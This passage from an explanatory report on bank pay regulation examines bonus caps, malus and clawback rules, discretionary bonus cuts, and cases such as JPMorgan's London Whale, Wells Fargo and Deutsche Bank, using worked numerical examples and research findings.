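| Variable pay per top manager | Up 32.1% |
| Fixed pay per top manager | Down 15.4% |
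| Tail risk, from share prices and the cost of insuring the bank's debt | No clear change |
| How strongly the bank's shares move with the market | Up 15–22% |
| Borrowing relative to shareholders' money | Up |
| Share value | No gain |

Tail risk has not clearly risen, which is some reassurance because the cost of insuring a bank's debt reflects investors' expectations as well as past events. But there are weak signs that this cost has been rising since early 2025, and the pay data cover only two years under the new rules. Stricter capital rules may also have limited the risks that bankers could take, whatever their pay.

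The two studies are hard to reconcile on market risk. Colonnello and colleagues find that bank shares moved more strongly with the market after the EU imposed the cap, while De Angelis and colleagues find the same after Britain removed it. A simple link between larger bonuses and more risk can't explain both results. De Angelis and colleagues consider the British change the cleaner test because the cap had not forced most banks outside Britain to change their pay, and because many other shocks occurred around 2014. But the first announcement date in their study fell during turmoil in British financial markets.

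The evidence about pay is clearer. Even after nearly a decade under the cap, variable pay rose most at British banks that had relied heavily on bonuses in 2013. De Angelis and colleagues attribute much of the overall rise to renewed competition for staff, which would explain why shareholders gained nothing from the cap's removal. The balance between bonuses and salary did not change significantly for material risk takers below senior management, the group most likely to include traders. The British reform therefore does not yet show how larger bonuses would affect the people who choose individual trades.

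## Cancelling and recovering bonuses after losses

Malus can cancel only the pay a bank still holds. Clawback can recover much older bonuses, but it is harder to enforce because the employee already has the money.

### Why cancelling is easier than recovering

| | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pay within reach | Deferred pay that hasn't vested | Pay the employee has received, back to a set date |
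| Who has to act | The firm withholds the money, and an employee who objects has to sue | The firm demands the money, and has to sue if the employee refuses |
| What someone has to prove | Usually the employee has to show that the firm owed the pay | Usually the firm has to show that a contract or law requires repayment |
| Main weakness | The loss may appear after the pay has vested | The employee may have spent the money, paid tax on it or moved abroad |

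Suppose the trader in the two-trade example received a 2 million bonus and paid 45% of it in tax, leaving 1.1 million. If the bank demands the full 2 million, the trader has to repay 900,000 that went to the government, which may not refund it. If the bank settles for 1.1 million, it recovers only 55% of the bonus. Malus mostly avoids the problem, because employees don't usually owe tax on an award until they receive it.

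Clawback can apply for longer than deferral. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) describes British rules of the time that made banks defer at least 40% of affected bankers' variable pay for three to seven years, but let them recover it for seven to ten years after the award.

If the bank always recovered every bonus from the ten years before a loss, a trader who made the risky trade every year would keep an average of 1.14 million a year, the same as with ten years of deferral. If the bank did so only half the time, the average would be 1.48 million. The safe trade pays 1.0 million, so even a ten-year clawback that the bank always enforces wouldn't quite deter this trader.

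### What triggers a recovery

Pay contracts and laws list the events that allow or require a firm to take back pay. These triggers differ mainly in how much judgment someone must use after the event.

| Trigger | What somebody has to judge | Does it apply when the risky trade loses 500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting restatement (the firm corrects its past accounts) | How much pay depended on the wrong figures | No, because the accounts were right |
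| Loss above a set size | Which people the loss belongs to | Yes, even if the trade was reasonable |
| Misconduct | Whether the employee broke a rule, and how seriously | Only if the trader broke a limit or hid the risk |
| Failure of risk management | What a careful person would have done | Yes, if the firm decides that the trade was careless |

Taking pay back after any large loss can discourage bad trades without anyone having to judge each one, though it looks unfair because it also punishes people who made a good bet and were unlucky. Suppose the trader has to pay 19 million whenever a trade loses 500 million. If the chance of that loss is 5% a year, the penalty costs the trader an average of 0.95 million a year, slightly more than the 0.9 million gained by choosing the risky trade. If the chance is 1%, the penalty costs an average of only 0.19 million, so the trader still makes the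 trade, as the owners would want. But few traders have 19 million, and those who do may refuse good trades to avoid even a small chance of losing that much.

A rule that cancels or recovers bonuses only for misconduct misses traders who stay within their risk limits, even though those limits may allow far too much risk. A rule that applies to failures of risk management covers these traders, but someone must judge after the loss how obvious the danger was beforehand.

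### The US rule for listed companies

American law on listed companies ties the recovery of bonuses to a restatement of accounts, the trigger that needs the least judgement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recover a year's bonuses from chief executives and finance chiefs if misconduct had led to a restatement. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the financial crisis, called for a broader rule, which the SEC finished in 2022.

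Rule 10D-1 makes stock exchanges require the companies they list to have a policy for recovering bonuses. Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026), in *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers*, explain that it goes beyond the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act by covering three years of pay, including both current and former executives, and applying to any material misstatement, whoever was at fault. The company has to act automatically, without waiting for the SEC.

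The executive returns only the amount above the bonus due under the corrected accounts. If an executive received 10% of a reported profit of 20 million and the corrected profit is 15 million, the company has to recover 500,000. The executive owes the full sum even after paying tax on it, and the company can't reimburse or insure them against the loss. Recovery removes the gain from wrong accounts but adds no penalty, so an executive who inflates profits still gains on average if there is some chance of not being caught.

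The rule doesn't cover the risky trade. The 20 million gain and the later 500 million loss were both real when the bank recorded them, so it has nothing to restate. The rule also excludes most traders because they aren't executive officers.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In early 2012, JPMorgan's investment office in London built such a large position in credit derivatives that other traders nicknamed one of its staff the London Whale. The office exceeded its risk limits in January, and at the end of that month the bank adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the office's measured risk. Newspapers reported the position in early April, and on 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, which eventually grew to about $6.2 billion.

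On 13 July, JPMorgan announced that it would take back about two years' pay from each of the London managers it held responsible, all of whom had lost their jobs. Ina Drew, the head of the investment office, had retired in May and voluntarily gave up a similar amount. In January 2013 the board cut the chief executive's pay for 2012 from about $23 million to $11.5 million.

The bank therefore acted quickly, about six months after the first breaches of its limits and three months after the press reports. But two years' pay is far less than the nine good years' bonuses needed to deter a single gamble in the two-trade example. Losing a job and a reputation would make up some of the difference.

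### Wells Fargo's sales scandal

To meet sales targets, branch employees at Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure on staff in December 2013. According to the board's later investigation, managers first told the board that sales practices were a significant risk in February 2014. The city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015.

On 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to regulators and the city of Los Angeles over accounts opened without customers' permission. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years, but no senior executive had yet forfeited any pay over the scandal. On 27 September, a week after senators questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, the board announced that he would forfeit unvested shares worth about $41 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, lost about $19 million.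 Stumpf retired two weeks later. In April 2017 the board recovered another $28 million from an award he had already received and cancelled Tolstedt's share options, worth about $47 million.

The board acted 31 months after it heard of the risk but only 19 days after the settlement became public. Of the roughly $135 million it took from the two executives, only $28 million had already been paid out, and recovering that part took longest. *Clawback provisions* (2016), an article from Arizona State University's W. P. Carey School of Business, used the case to argue that how strict a clawback is depends on the company enforcing it.

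Rule 10D-1 would have made little difference to either bank. Wells Fargo's fake accounts brought in too little money to require a restatement. JPMorgan restated its profit for the first quarter of 2012 by $459 million, but it did so in July, before it had set that year's bonuses.

Firms also have reason not to recover bonuses from their own executives, because doing so is unpopular with the people they want to hire and keep. In 2023 the US Department of Justice began a pilot programme to encourage recoveries. According to Logue and colleagues, a company under criminal investigation could reduce its fine by the amount it recovered from the staff responsible. The programme helps with crimes but does not cover reckless banking that is legal, as much of it is.

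### Whether the threat changes behaviour

JPMorgan's pay terms already allowed the bank to recover bonuses when its staff made the trades, and evidently didn't stop them. But a case like this doesn't show how many other trades the same terms prevented. Researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics studied the question in laboratory experiments.

In the first, participants chose one of six assets with different risks and returns. They first invested an imaginary inheritance, with no bonus, and then invested for an imaginary bank, with the chance to earn a bonus in real cash. Harris and colleagues randomly assigned them one of three kinds of bonus. One group got a share of any gain, another got the same share up to a cap, and the malus group got it only if the asset also avoided a loss in the following period.

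People with the uncapped, unconditional bonus took more risk than they had with their own imaginary money. The groups with a cap or malus were less likely to choose high-risk assets. A high performance target, which can make a bonus cap ineffective, also weakened malus. When participants had to reach such a target to get any bonus, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

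The experiment also tested effort, by letting participants reveal extra assets if they solved tedious sums (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*).

| Bonus | Average number of sums attempted | Participants who attempted none |
|---|---|---|
| Share of any gain | 11.5 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 19.3% |
| Malus | 10.3 | 6.8% |

Malus therefore reduced risk-taking without a clear loss of effort, while the cap seems to have made some people stop trying. This gives banks a reason to prefer malus if they want staff to search for good investments.

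In a second experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane made some bonuses depend on outperforming other people. This competition increased risk-taking and significantly weakened the effect of both the cap and the malus. Participants took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss, a condition that works like a gate.

Participants in these experiments played for small sums. In the malus group, a later loss always cancelled the bonus, whereas real bankers can hope that a committee will let them keep it. Neither experiment tested clawback, since nobody had to return money they had already taken home.

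The evidence on clawback comes from companies that adopted it voluntarily. W. P. Carey reports that by 2013, about 60% of the 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies in a Standard & Poor's index had clawback terms. Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* that these terms made a company's share returns less volatile, partly because managers invested and borrowed more conservatively. An earlier draft of the paper examined 242 companies that had adopted the terms, according to SF Magazine's *Clawback Provisions for Executive Compensation*.

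A board may adopt a clawback because it is becoming more cautious anyway, which makes the clawback's own effect hard to isolate. Babenko and colleagues tried to address this by matching companies that had clawbacks with similar ones that didn't, and by using instrumental variables, as Efing and colleagues did for traders' bonuses. All the methods gave results in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible. But lower volatility doesn't necessarily mean less tail risk. Companies have also rarely invoked clawbacks, so it is a little surprising that executives would respond to them. Executives may have reacted to the threat alone, or to other changes the board made at the same time.

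### The unfinished rule on bank pay

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act was meant to cover bank risk that never leads to a restatement. It orders six federal agencies to write joint rules or guidelines for financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. According to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016), the agencies must prohibit pay that encourages inappropriate risks, either because it is excessive or because it could lead to a material loss. Institutions would also have to report their pay arrangements to regulators.

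Congress set a deadline of April 2011. The agencies published a proposal that month and received more than 10,000 comments, according to bankregblog's *The Third Attempt at Section 956*. A second proposal, in 2016, would have made large institutions consider cutting unpaid bonuses after a serious failure of risk management. It would also have required terms allowing them to claw back paid bonuses for seven years after vesting, but only for misconduct, fraud or misrepresentation. The agencies never finished the rule, partly because the administration changed.

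In May 2024 four agencies proposed the 2016 text again, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC didn't join them. The head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, said the proposal wouldn't advance without all six agencies (ABA Banking Journal, *Some banking agencies seek to once again place restrictions on incentive compensation*, 2024). The Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, had told Congress in March that he first wanted to understand what problem the rule would solve (Troutman, 2024).

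In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged all six agencies to finish the rule. They agreed, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025). But the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda that year, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), and told the GAO in December that it couldn't act alone. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve had no progress to report. Some agency leaders want general principles and others want specific requirements. Because the law requires a joint rule, any one agency can block it.

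The GAO's review also gives some support to Powell's doubt. It compared three banks that failed in early 2023 with eight similar banks. Incentive pay made up a median of 86% of executives' pay at the failed banks and 83% at the others, and every bank's pay packages included features that regulators recommend to limit risk. A rule on pay design might therefore have changed little at the failed banks.

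A rule for recovering pay could have mattered more. From January 2021 to March 2023, top executives at the failed banks received about $130 million in share awards and disposed of shares worth about $214 million. One bank paid bonuses on the day it failed. The RECOUP Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2023, would have let the FDIC recover bonuses and share-sale profits from the two years before a failure, but it didn't become law.

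### A penalty for negligent executives

Logue and colleagues propose a civil penalty that doesn't depend on the bank's pay contracts. An executive would have to pay if three conditions hold:

- The executive was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable banker in the same role.
- The negligence substantially increased the risk that the bank would collapse.
- The bank failed, or the government rescued it from its own difficulties. Ordinary emergency loans from the Federal Reserve and help offered to all banks wouldn't count.

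The baseline penalty would be all the executive's pay from the previous five years, including salary and benefits. It could triple for gross negligence or crime. Executives couldn't insure against it, and leaving the bank wouldn't protect them. Because salary counts, a bank couldn't weaken the threat by replacing bonuses with fixed pay, as it can with malus. The penalty would also cover banks whose shares don't trade on an exchange, about 86% of American banks.

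Logue and colleagues argue that a penalty is stronger if it applies only to negligent executives than if it applies after every collapse, because no executive can pay for the full damage of a collapse. Suppose an executive has 10 million to lose, and being careful costs the executive 1 million in lost bonuses but reduces the chance of collapse from 15% to 7%.

| When the executive loses the 10 million | Average penalty if careless | Average penalty if careful | Saving from being careful |
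|---|---|---|---|
| After any collapse | 1.5 million | 0.7 million | 0.8 million |
| After a collapse, if negligent | 1.5 million | 0 | 1.5 million |
| Only if negligence caused the collapse | 0.8 million | 0 | 0.8 million |

Only the second rule makes care worth its cost of 1 million. The third row illustrates an objection by the economists Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Barbara Mangan, who showed that a negligence rule loses its advantage if the authorities must also prove that the negligence caused the harm. Logue and colleagues therefore ask only for proof that negligence made a collapse substantially more likely.

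The second rule still depends on courts recognising negligence. Banks have to take risks, and after a collapse almost any risk can look foolish. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen warns that negligence liability can make managers too cautious. She would instead hold directors responsible, and only for bad faith, in which she includes failing to seek out information about wrongdoing. Logue and colleagues reply that executives make the daily decisions, and that courts could look for plain failures. They give examples from Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, such as removing protection against rising interest rates while rates were going up, and repeatedly ignoring warnings from risk staff.

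A heavy penalty could also scare good people away from banking. Logue and colleagues think the negligence test reduces this danger, since careful executives should owe nothing. They describe five years' pay as a placeholder until researchers find a better figure, and it may be too low. Suppose the trader in the two-trade example runs a bank that a 500 million loss would sink, and has earned a salary of 0.5 million and a bonus of 1.0 million in each of the past five years. The basic penalty would be 7.5 million, well below the 18 million needed to deter one gamble. Tripling it to 22.5 million would deter the gamble if the penalty were certain, but not if the trader had an even chance of escaping it.

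The threat could even encourage risk-taking once a bank is in trouble. An executive who already expects to lose five years' pay has little more to lose from a gamble that might save the bank. Logue and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adjusting the penalty to the circumstances, but even a tripled penalty seems unlikely to deter someone who can't pay the basic one.

Enforcement is probably the biggest problem. The FDIC can already sue executives of failed banks for gross negligence, and since 2008 it has reached nearly 1,000 settlements with executives, directors and other professionals. But Logue and colleagues argue that the FDIC mostly pursues cases that insurers will pay for, which brings in money without costing the executives much. A ban on this insurance would remove that money and give the FDIC less reason to sue.

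Congress could avoid relying on the FDIC by letting private citizens sue on the government's behalf in return for a share of the penalty. They would have a stronger reason than the FDIC to bring cases, including weak ones against executives who had merely been unlucky.

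## Why managers' discretion to cut bonuses rarely deters risk

Most of the cuts and recoveries described so far happen only if someone decides to make them. A discretionary cut deters a trader from taking a risk only if four things are true:

- Whoever sets the bonus learns about the risk.
- That person is willing to cut the bonus.
- The cut is large enough to change which trade pays better.
- The trader expects all of this when choosing the trade.

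Suppose a manager has a 30% chance of noticing a risky trade before setting the bonus and a 30% chance of acting on it, and then cuts the bonus by 20%. The expected cut is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8% of the bonus. In the two-trade example, that is 36,000 out of 2 million. The average bonus is 1.9 million from the risky trade and 1.0 million from the safe one, so the expected cut would have to exceed 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9) to make the risky trade pay less.

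| | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting | Size of cut | Expected cut | Average bonus from the risky trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 30% | 20% | 1.8% | 1.87 million |
| Manager always notices | 100% | 30% | 20% | 6% | 1.79 million |
| Manager always notices and acts | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 1.52 million |
| Manager cancels the whole bonus | 30% | 30% | 100% | 9% | 1.73 million |

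To deter risk-taking, even a manager who cancelled the whole bonus would need about a 69% chance of noticing the risk and a 69% chance of acting on it. These percentages are illustrative, but research on how managers judge their staff gives reasons to expect the real ones to be low.

If the bank waits for the loss before cutting the bonus, it will notice the risk, because a 500 million loss is obvious. But to deter the trader, the penalty then has to exceed 18 million, or 60 million if the trader thinks there is only a 30% chance that the bank will impose it.

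### Noticing the risk

In a good year, the manager sees only a profit of 20 million, whether or not it came from the risky trade. Suppose the manager initially thinks a trader is equally likely to have found a safe way of earning 20 million or to be making the risky trade. Because the risky trade succeeds 95% of the time, each good year makes the manager only slightly more confident in the trader. The estimated chance that the trader is gambling falls from 50% to 49% after one good year and to 44% after five.

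To learn more, the manager has to examine the trader's positions, which takes time and expertise. Bol (2011) found in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* that managers gave more generous and more similar ratings when information about their staff was harder to gather.

Comparing the trader with others in the same market could also help, because unusually high profits may be a sign of unusual risk. But people with a lot of discretion over bonuses don't necessarily make such comparisons. In a dissertation on executive pay, Tsui found that firms with mainly discretionary bonuses made little use of information about their peers' performance. Firms that left little to discretion used it most, apparently by building it into the targets at the start of the year. Tsui studied executives, so this is only indirect evidence about how banks judge traders.

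### Wanting to make the cut

Managers tend to rate their staff generously. Research cited in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* found that 60 to 70% of employees were rated in the top two of five categories, and that ratings were more generous when they determined pay.

Prendergast and Topel (1996) offer an explanation for part of this pattern in *Favoritism in Organizations*. In their model, a supervisor cares about an employee's pay as well as her own, and the firm penalises her when her rating differs from its own information. The supervisor chooses how far to distort the rating:

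Distortion = (liking for the employee × effect of the rating on pay) ÷ penalty for inaccuracy

Suppose a supervisor values an extra 1,000 for a favoured employee as much as 100 for herself, and each rating point adds 10,000 to the employee's pay. Each point of inflation is then worth 1,000 to her. If the firm fines her 500 times the square of the error in points, she inflates the rating by one point. If the firm doubles the pay per point to 20,000, she inflates it by two points, and the employee gains 40,000 instead of 10,000. Larger penalties for risk may therefore make managers less willing to give the ratings that trigger them.

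The model also allows for supervisors who dislike an employee and rate them too harshly, so favouritism alone makes cuts arbitrary but not rarer. Arbitrary cuts still do little to deter risk-taking, because they depend more on the trader's relationship with the boss than on what the trader does.

Bol found that close relationships between managers and employees led to more generous ratings. Even requiring managers to give some low ratings doesn't remove the problem. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* reports that supervisors in a firm with such a quota gave higher ratings to people they had worked with for longer.

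Managers may also use discretion to protect staff from a bad year. In *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues studied 526 department managers at 250 car dealerships and concluded that dealerships used subjective bonuses partly to make up for weak performance measures and partly to insure managers against a fall in pay. Such protection may be sensible when sales fall for reasons outside anyone's control, but a trader who expects it after a loss has less reason to avoid losses.

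The manager making the cut may also profit from the risk. Suppose the head of a trading desk receives 1% of its profit and never pays for its losses. The risky trade earns her 190,000 a year on average, compared with 100,000 from the safe trade. If the trader resigns over a bonus cut, the desk head also loses the 200,000 she would have earned from the trader's work in a good year.

Prendergast and Topel consider giving supervisors a share of what their staff produce, so that supervisors lose money when they rate people unfairly. They warn that this could tempt supervisors to underpay their staff. It could also give supervisors the same interest in the risky trade as the head of the desk has.

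Senior managers could overrule a lenient supervisor, but they often seem reluctant to overrule anyone. Prendergast and Topel cite a 1979 survey of 128 firms that let workers complain to senior management about their supervisors' decisions. Almost half of the firms never overturned a decision during the period studied. The survey covered workers' complaints, but a risk officer who thinks a bonus is too generous may meet the same reluctance.

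### Making the cut large enough

A manager who does cut a bonus may cut it too little. Supervisors tend to give employees similar ratings, and Prendergast and Topel show that checking those ratings can cause this. If the firm penalises a supervisor for disagreeing with its other information, she moves her rating towards what she expects that information to show. For example, if she gives her own observation half the weight, an employee who seems four points worse than expected gets a rating only two points lower. The effect is most harmful when she has found a risk that nobody else has seen.

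Many bonus schemes also limit the size of a discretionary change. Two pay consultants writing in Bank Director, a trade publication, describe schemes in which a committee can multiply executives' bonuses by 0.8 to 1.2. Bisman, Malafis and Bonner, also pay consultants, give a typical range of 15% to 25% in either direction. Even if the bank were certain to impose a 25% cut, the trader in the two-trade example would still receive an average of 1.43 million from the risky trade. These limits can make pay more predictable, but they rule out a cut large enough to deter this trade.

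### Keeping the threat once the profit is in

Suppose a bank announces that it will halve the bonus of anyone who makes a certain risky trade. A trader makes it anyway, earns 20 million, and threatens to resign if the bank halves the bonus. Paying the other half would cost the bank 1 million, while replacing the trader might cost 5 million.

If relenting leads one other trader to switch from the safe trade to the risky one, it costs the bank a further 16 million a year on average. But in 95% of years, that trader makes a profit of 20 million instead of 10 million, so relenting appears to have been the right decision. By the time the loss occurs, the manager may have moved to another job.

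Traders can anticipate this. They may also be unable to tell what would lead to a cut, as happened at the financial services company where superiors changed their criteria from one quarter to the next. After a well-publicised cut, however, traders might overestimate the chance of another and be deterred for as long as they did.

### Deutsche Bank's retention awards

Managers can also use their discretion to add pay. Deutsche Bank's *Compensation Report 2016* (2017) reports that the bank cut its bonus pool by 77%, from €2,406 million for 2015 to €546 million for 2016. Vice-presidents and more senior staff received no bonus for their individual performance. But in early 2017 the bank gave 5,522 employees retention awards worth €1,108 million in total, an average of about €200,000 each, half in cash and half in shares.

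The bank said it had made the awards to keep important employees, not to reward past work, so it didn't count them as pay for 2016. With the awards included, the bonus pool fell by 31% instead of 77%. GlobalCapital's *Telling a bonus from a ‘retention award’* called the distinction "wilfully obtuse" and asked how the bank could identify key contributors except by their recent performance. The bank had counted the previous year's similar "key position awards" as variable pay.

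The headline figure overstates how generous the awards were. The bank deferred all of them (for four to five years for material risk takers) and could cancel them for misconduct or for a deal that went badly wrong. The shares would lapse unless the share price reached a target, which GlobalCapital put at €22. If we count the shares as worthless, total variable pay fell by 54%. The awards also gave recipients more unpaid money to lose, which strengthens malus if the bank is prepared to use it.

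Deutsche Bank seldom reduced deferred pay in this way. In 2016 its explicit risk adjustments for material risk takers came to €13 million, or 0.6% of the €2,318 million of deferred pay outstanding at the start of the year. The low figure doesn't prove the bank was lenient, because it doesn't show how many people deserved a cut.

Some of the deferred pay at Deutsche Bank would also lapse if the management board determined that the group had made a loss. The board confirmed that the profit conditions for 2016 had been met, although the bank's *Annual Report 2016* shows a pre-tax loss of €810 million. The pay terms may define profit differently from the accounts, but the example shows that a condition that looks automatic can depend on a decision by management.

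Deutsche Bank restored its bonus pool to €2.2 billion for 2017, despite a third consecutive annual loss. Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank Awards Staff $2.7 Billion in Bonuses for Last Year* (2018) reported that the earlier cut had led many of the bank's best people to leave. The chief executive, John Cryan, wrote to shareholders that the bank could not repeat the cut. He and the rest of the management board gave up their own bonuses.

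The cut for 2016 fell on careful and careless senior staff alike, so it gave nobody a particular reason to take less risk. Cryan may have been right that the bank needed to pay more to keep its staff, but his letter gave employees good reason to doubt that the bank would make another cut on that scale.

### The case for judgement

Replacing judgement with a formula creates other problems, and *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives several examples. The food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if their division's earnings rose from the year before, so managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and the mechanics persuaded customers to buy unnecessary repairs.

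In Baker and colleagues' model, employees know which actions will raise the measured result without making the firm more valuable. The firm can limit this gaming by lowering the bonus rate. If the bonus depends only on the measured result, the best rate is 1 ÷ (1 + v) of the full rate the firm would pay with no distortion, where v is the variance of the measure's distortion. A variance of 1 therefore halves the rate. A manager who can see which results came from gaming can do better by withholding the bonus for those results and paying the full rate for the rest.

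Managers can also use their judgement to account for risks that nobody foresaw. A charge of 2% of a trade's maximum loss can't be applied to a new product if nobody has worked out that maximum, but a manager who understands the danger can still cut the bonus. Vague criteria are also harder to exploit. Baker and colleagues describe a law firm, a composite of real ones, whose pay committee refused to publish fixed weights for its criteria because partners would then work for the formula instead of the firm. The partners eventually complained that the system wasn't objective enough.

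Courts can't enforce a bonus that depends on judgement, so employees have to trust the firm to pay. In the model, the firm pays only if that trust is worth more than the money it could save by not paying. If trust adds 100,000 a year to profit and the firm discounts future profit at 10% a year, it can credibly promise bonuses of up to 1 million (100,000 ÷ 0.1). If worse prospects halve the value of that trust, the limit falls to 500,000. Such promises are therefore least reliable at a declining firm, whose owners may also have the most reason to gamble.

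Paying partly by formula can make a firm's promise of discretionary bonuses more credible. At Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, about half of workers' income came from a fixed payment for each item they produced, and the other half was a bonus based on their supervisors' ratings. Baker and colleagues argue that the payments per item made workers so productive that the company would have lost too much if it had broken their trust by cheating them on the bonus. But if a formula works almost perfectly, the firm needs that trust less, and its promises of discretionary bonuses may stop being credible.

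A fixed bonus pool also makes the firm's judgement easier to trust. As Baldenius and Glover explain, the firm commits to the total and uses judgement only to divide it, so it can't save money by giving everyone bad ratings. Rajan and Reichelstein (2006) show in *Subjective Performance Indicators and Discretionary Bonus Pools* that such pools are the best available option when a firm has to rely on subjective information about a group. They still cost more than contracts based on verifiable results.

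A fixed bonus pool does little to deter risks that the whole group takes. If ten traders share 10 million and all of them make the risky trade, cutting one trader's share only raises the others', and the group still receives 10 million. The firm can avoid this by paying part of the pool to someone outside the group, which *Objective versus Subjective Indicators of Managerial Performance* allows for.

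The case for judgement is strong when a manager can see something the formula misses. A supervisor can usually tell whether a worker is cooperative, and may learn that a trader hid a position or ignored a warning. But Baker and colleagues' analysis of how judgement corrects a formula assumes that the firm sees the distortion perfectly after the event. They accept that real judgements will probably be less complete. Judgements of tail risk are likely to be the least complete.

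### Structured discretion

A firm can keep some judgement but make a cut the default. Suppose it announces at the start of the year that any trader who, without the risk department's approval, takes a position that could lose more than 100 million will forfeit at least 70% of the bonus. The compensation committee can waive the cut but must give written reasons. If the committee does nothing, the cut stands, whereas under ordinary discretion the trader would get the full bonus.

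If the bank detects 80% of such positions and the committee upholds 90% of the cuts, the expected cut is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50% of the bonus. The risky trade then pays an average of 0.94 million, slightly less than the safe one. The committee can still spare a trader who had a good reason for the position and make larger cuts in serious cases.

The permitted range matters as much as the default. A multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2 lets the committee increase bonuses but cut them by no more than 20%. Bank Director's article also describes a risk modifier that can only reduce the bonus pool, to zero if necessary. This modifier would need a minimum cut, or a committee could respond to a serious failure with a token reduction. The rule should also cover retention awards and other special payments, so that managers can't use them to restore the money that was cut.

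Bisman and colleagues recommend telling staff the criteria at the start of the year and applying discretion consistently in good and bad years, so that it doesn't become a way to raise pay whenever results are poor. They are practitioners and offer no evidence that this changes how much risk people take.

Using several evaluators can make the system harder to manipulate. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee can easily please one person with known biases, but will find it harder to please several with different biases. More evaluators may also notice more. If three people each had an independent 30% chance of spotting the risky trade, there would be a 66% chance that at least one spotted it. The gain is much smaller if all three rely on the same profit report, so at least one needs separate information about the trader's positions.

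A risk officer with enough power to be heard can provide that information. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) studied the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) to test whether such power makes a difference. They built an index from signs of a strong risk function, including whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

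Banks that scored higher on the index in 2006 held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis. Between 2000 and 2008, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk the following year. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on the stock market's worst days, which isn't the same as the chance of a rare loss on a particular trade. In the published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, they again found lower tail risk at banks with stronger risk functions.

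Cautious banks may both take less risk and give risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli partly controlled for this by comparing each bank with itself over time and allowing for the effect of past risk on the choice of controls. This accounts for lasting differences in culture between banks, but a new chief executive could still change both risk-taking and the risk officer's power at once. A powerful risk officer may also reduce risk by blocking trades, without influencing bonuses. The study therefore supports strong risk functions, but it doesn't show that their involvement in pay reduces risk.

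Requiring every bank to appoint a risk officer may achieve less. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks treated the risk officers and risk committees that the Dodd-Frank Act required as a nuisance. Formal independence may not be enough for pay decisions either, because people without a stake in a division's profit can still fear losing its best staff. Deutsche Bank's pay committee included the chief risk officer and nobody from the business divisions, but the management board still granted the retention awards.

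The committee's power to waive cuts is still the weak point. With an 80% chance of detection and a 70% cut, the risky trade becomes the better choice again if the committee waives more than about 15% of cuts. If the committee gives its reasons in writing, the board can count the waivers and challenge them. Publishing the count inside the firm would let traders see whether the committee actually makes the cuts it threatens.

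## What happened when firms relied on discretion

Outsiders rarely learn that a board considered cutting a bonus and decided against it. Bank supervisors can demand the board's papers, interview directors and count the cuts. Their reports help show which condition for deterrence fails in practice: noticing the risk, being willing to cut the bonus, cutting it by enough, or making employees expect the cut.

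### The Federal Reserve's review of 25 banks

The Federal Reserve began its review of bank pay in late 2009 and published the results in October 2011. The 25 firms it reviewed were 16 American companies, including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and the US operations of nine foreign banks, including Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse. More than 150 people from the Federal Reserve and other agencies took part. They read internal policies, met executives and members of compensation committees, and looked closely at pay in trading and mortgage lending at several firms.

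The supervisors were also trying to change the practices they were studying. They told each firm what was wrong with its pay system, and the firm wrote a plan to fix it. When the supervisors reported progress, they were therefore partly assessing their own work.

When the review began, no firm had a well-developed strategy for adjusting bonuses for risk, and many made no effective adjustments. Deferring bonuses was fairly common, but few firms reduced deferred pay when risks turned out badly. No firm had systematically identified which employees could influence its risks. Risk staff often did no more than report people who had broken internal rules.

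By 2011 every firm adjusted at least some employees' bonuses for risk. On average, the firms deferred more than 60% of senior executives' variable pay, usually for three years. Almost all the firms could reduce some employees' deferred pay after large losses. Most also had clawback terms, but these covered only misconduct, breaches of company policy and accounting restatements. The Federal Reserve thought the clawback terms were too narrow to have much effect on risk-taking.

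Some firms cancelled deferred pay by formula and others by judgement. A third group set a performance trigger in advance and let a committee decide how much to cancel if results fell below it. The trigger makes it harder to overlook a bad result, but employees still can't tell how much they would lose.

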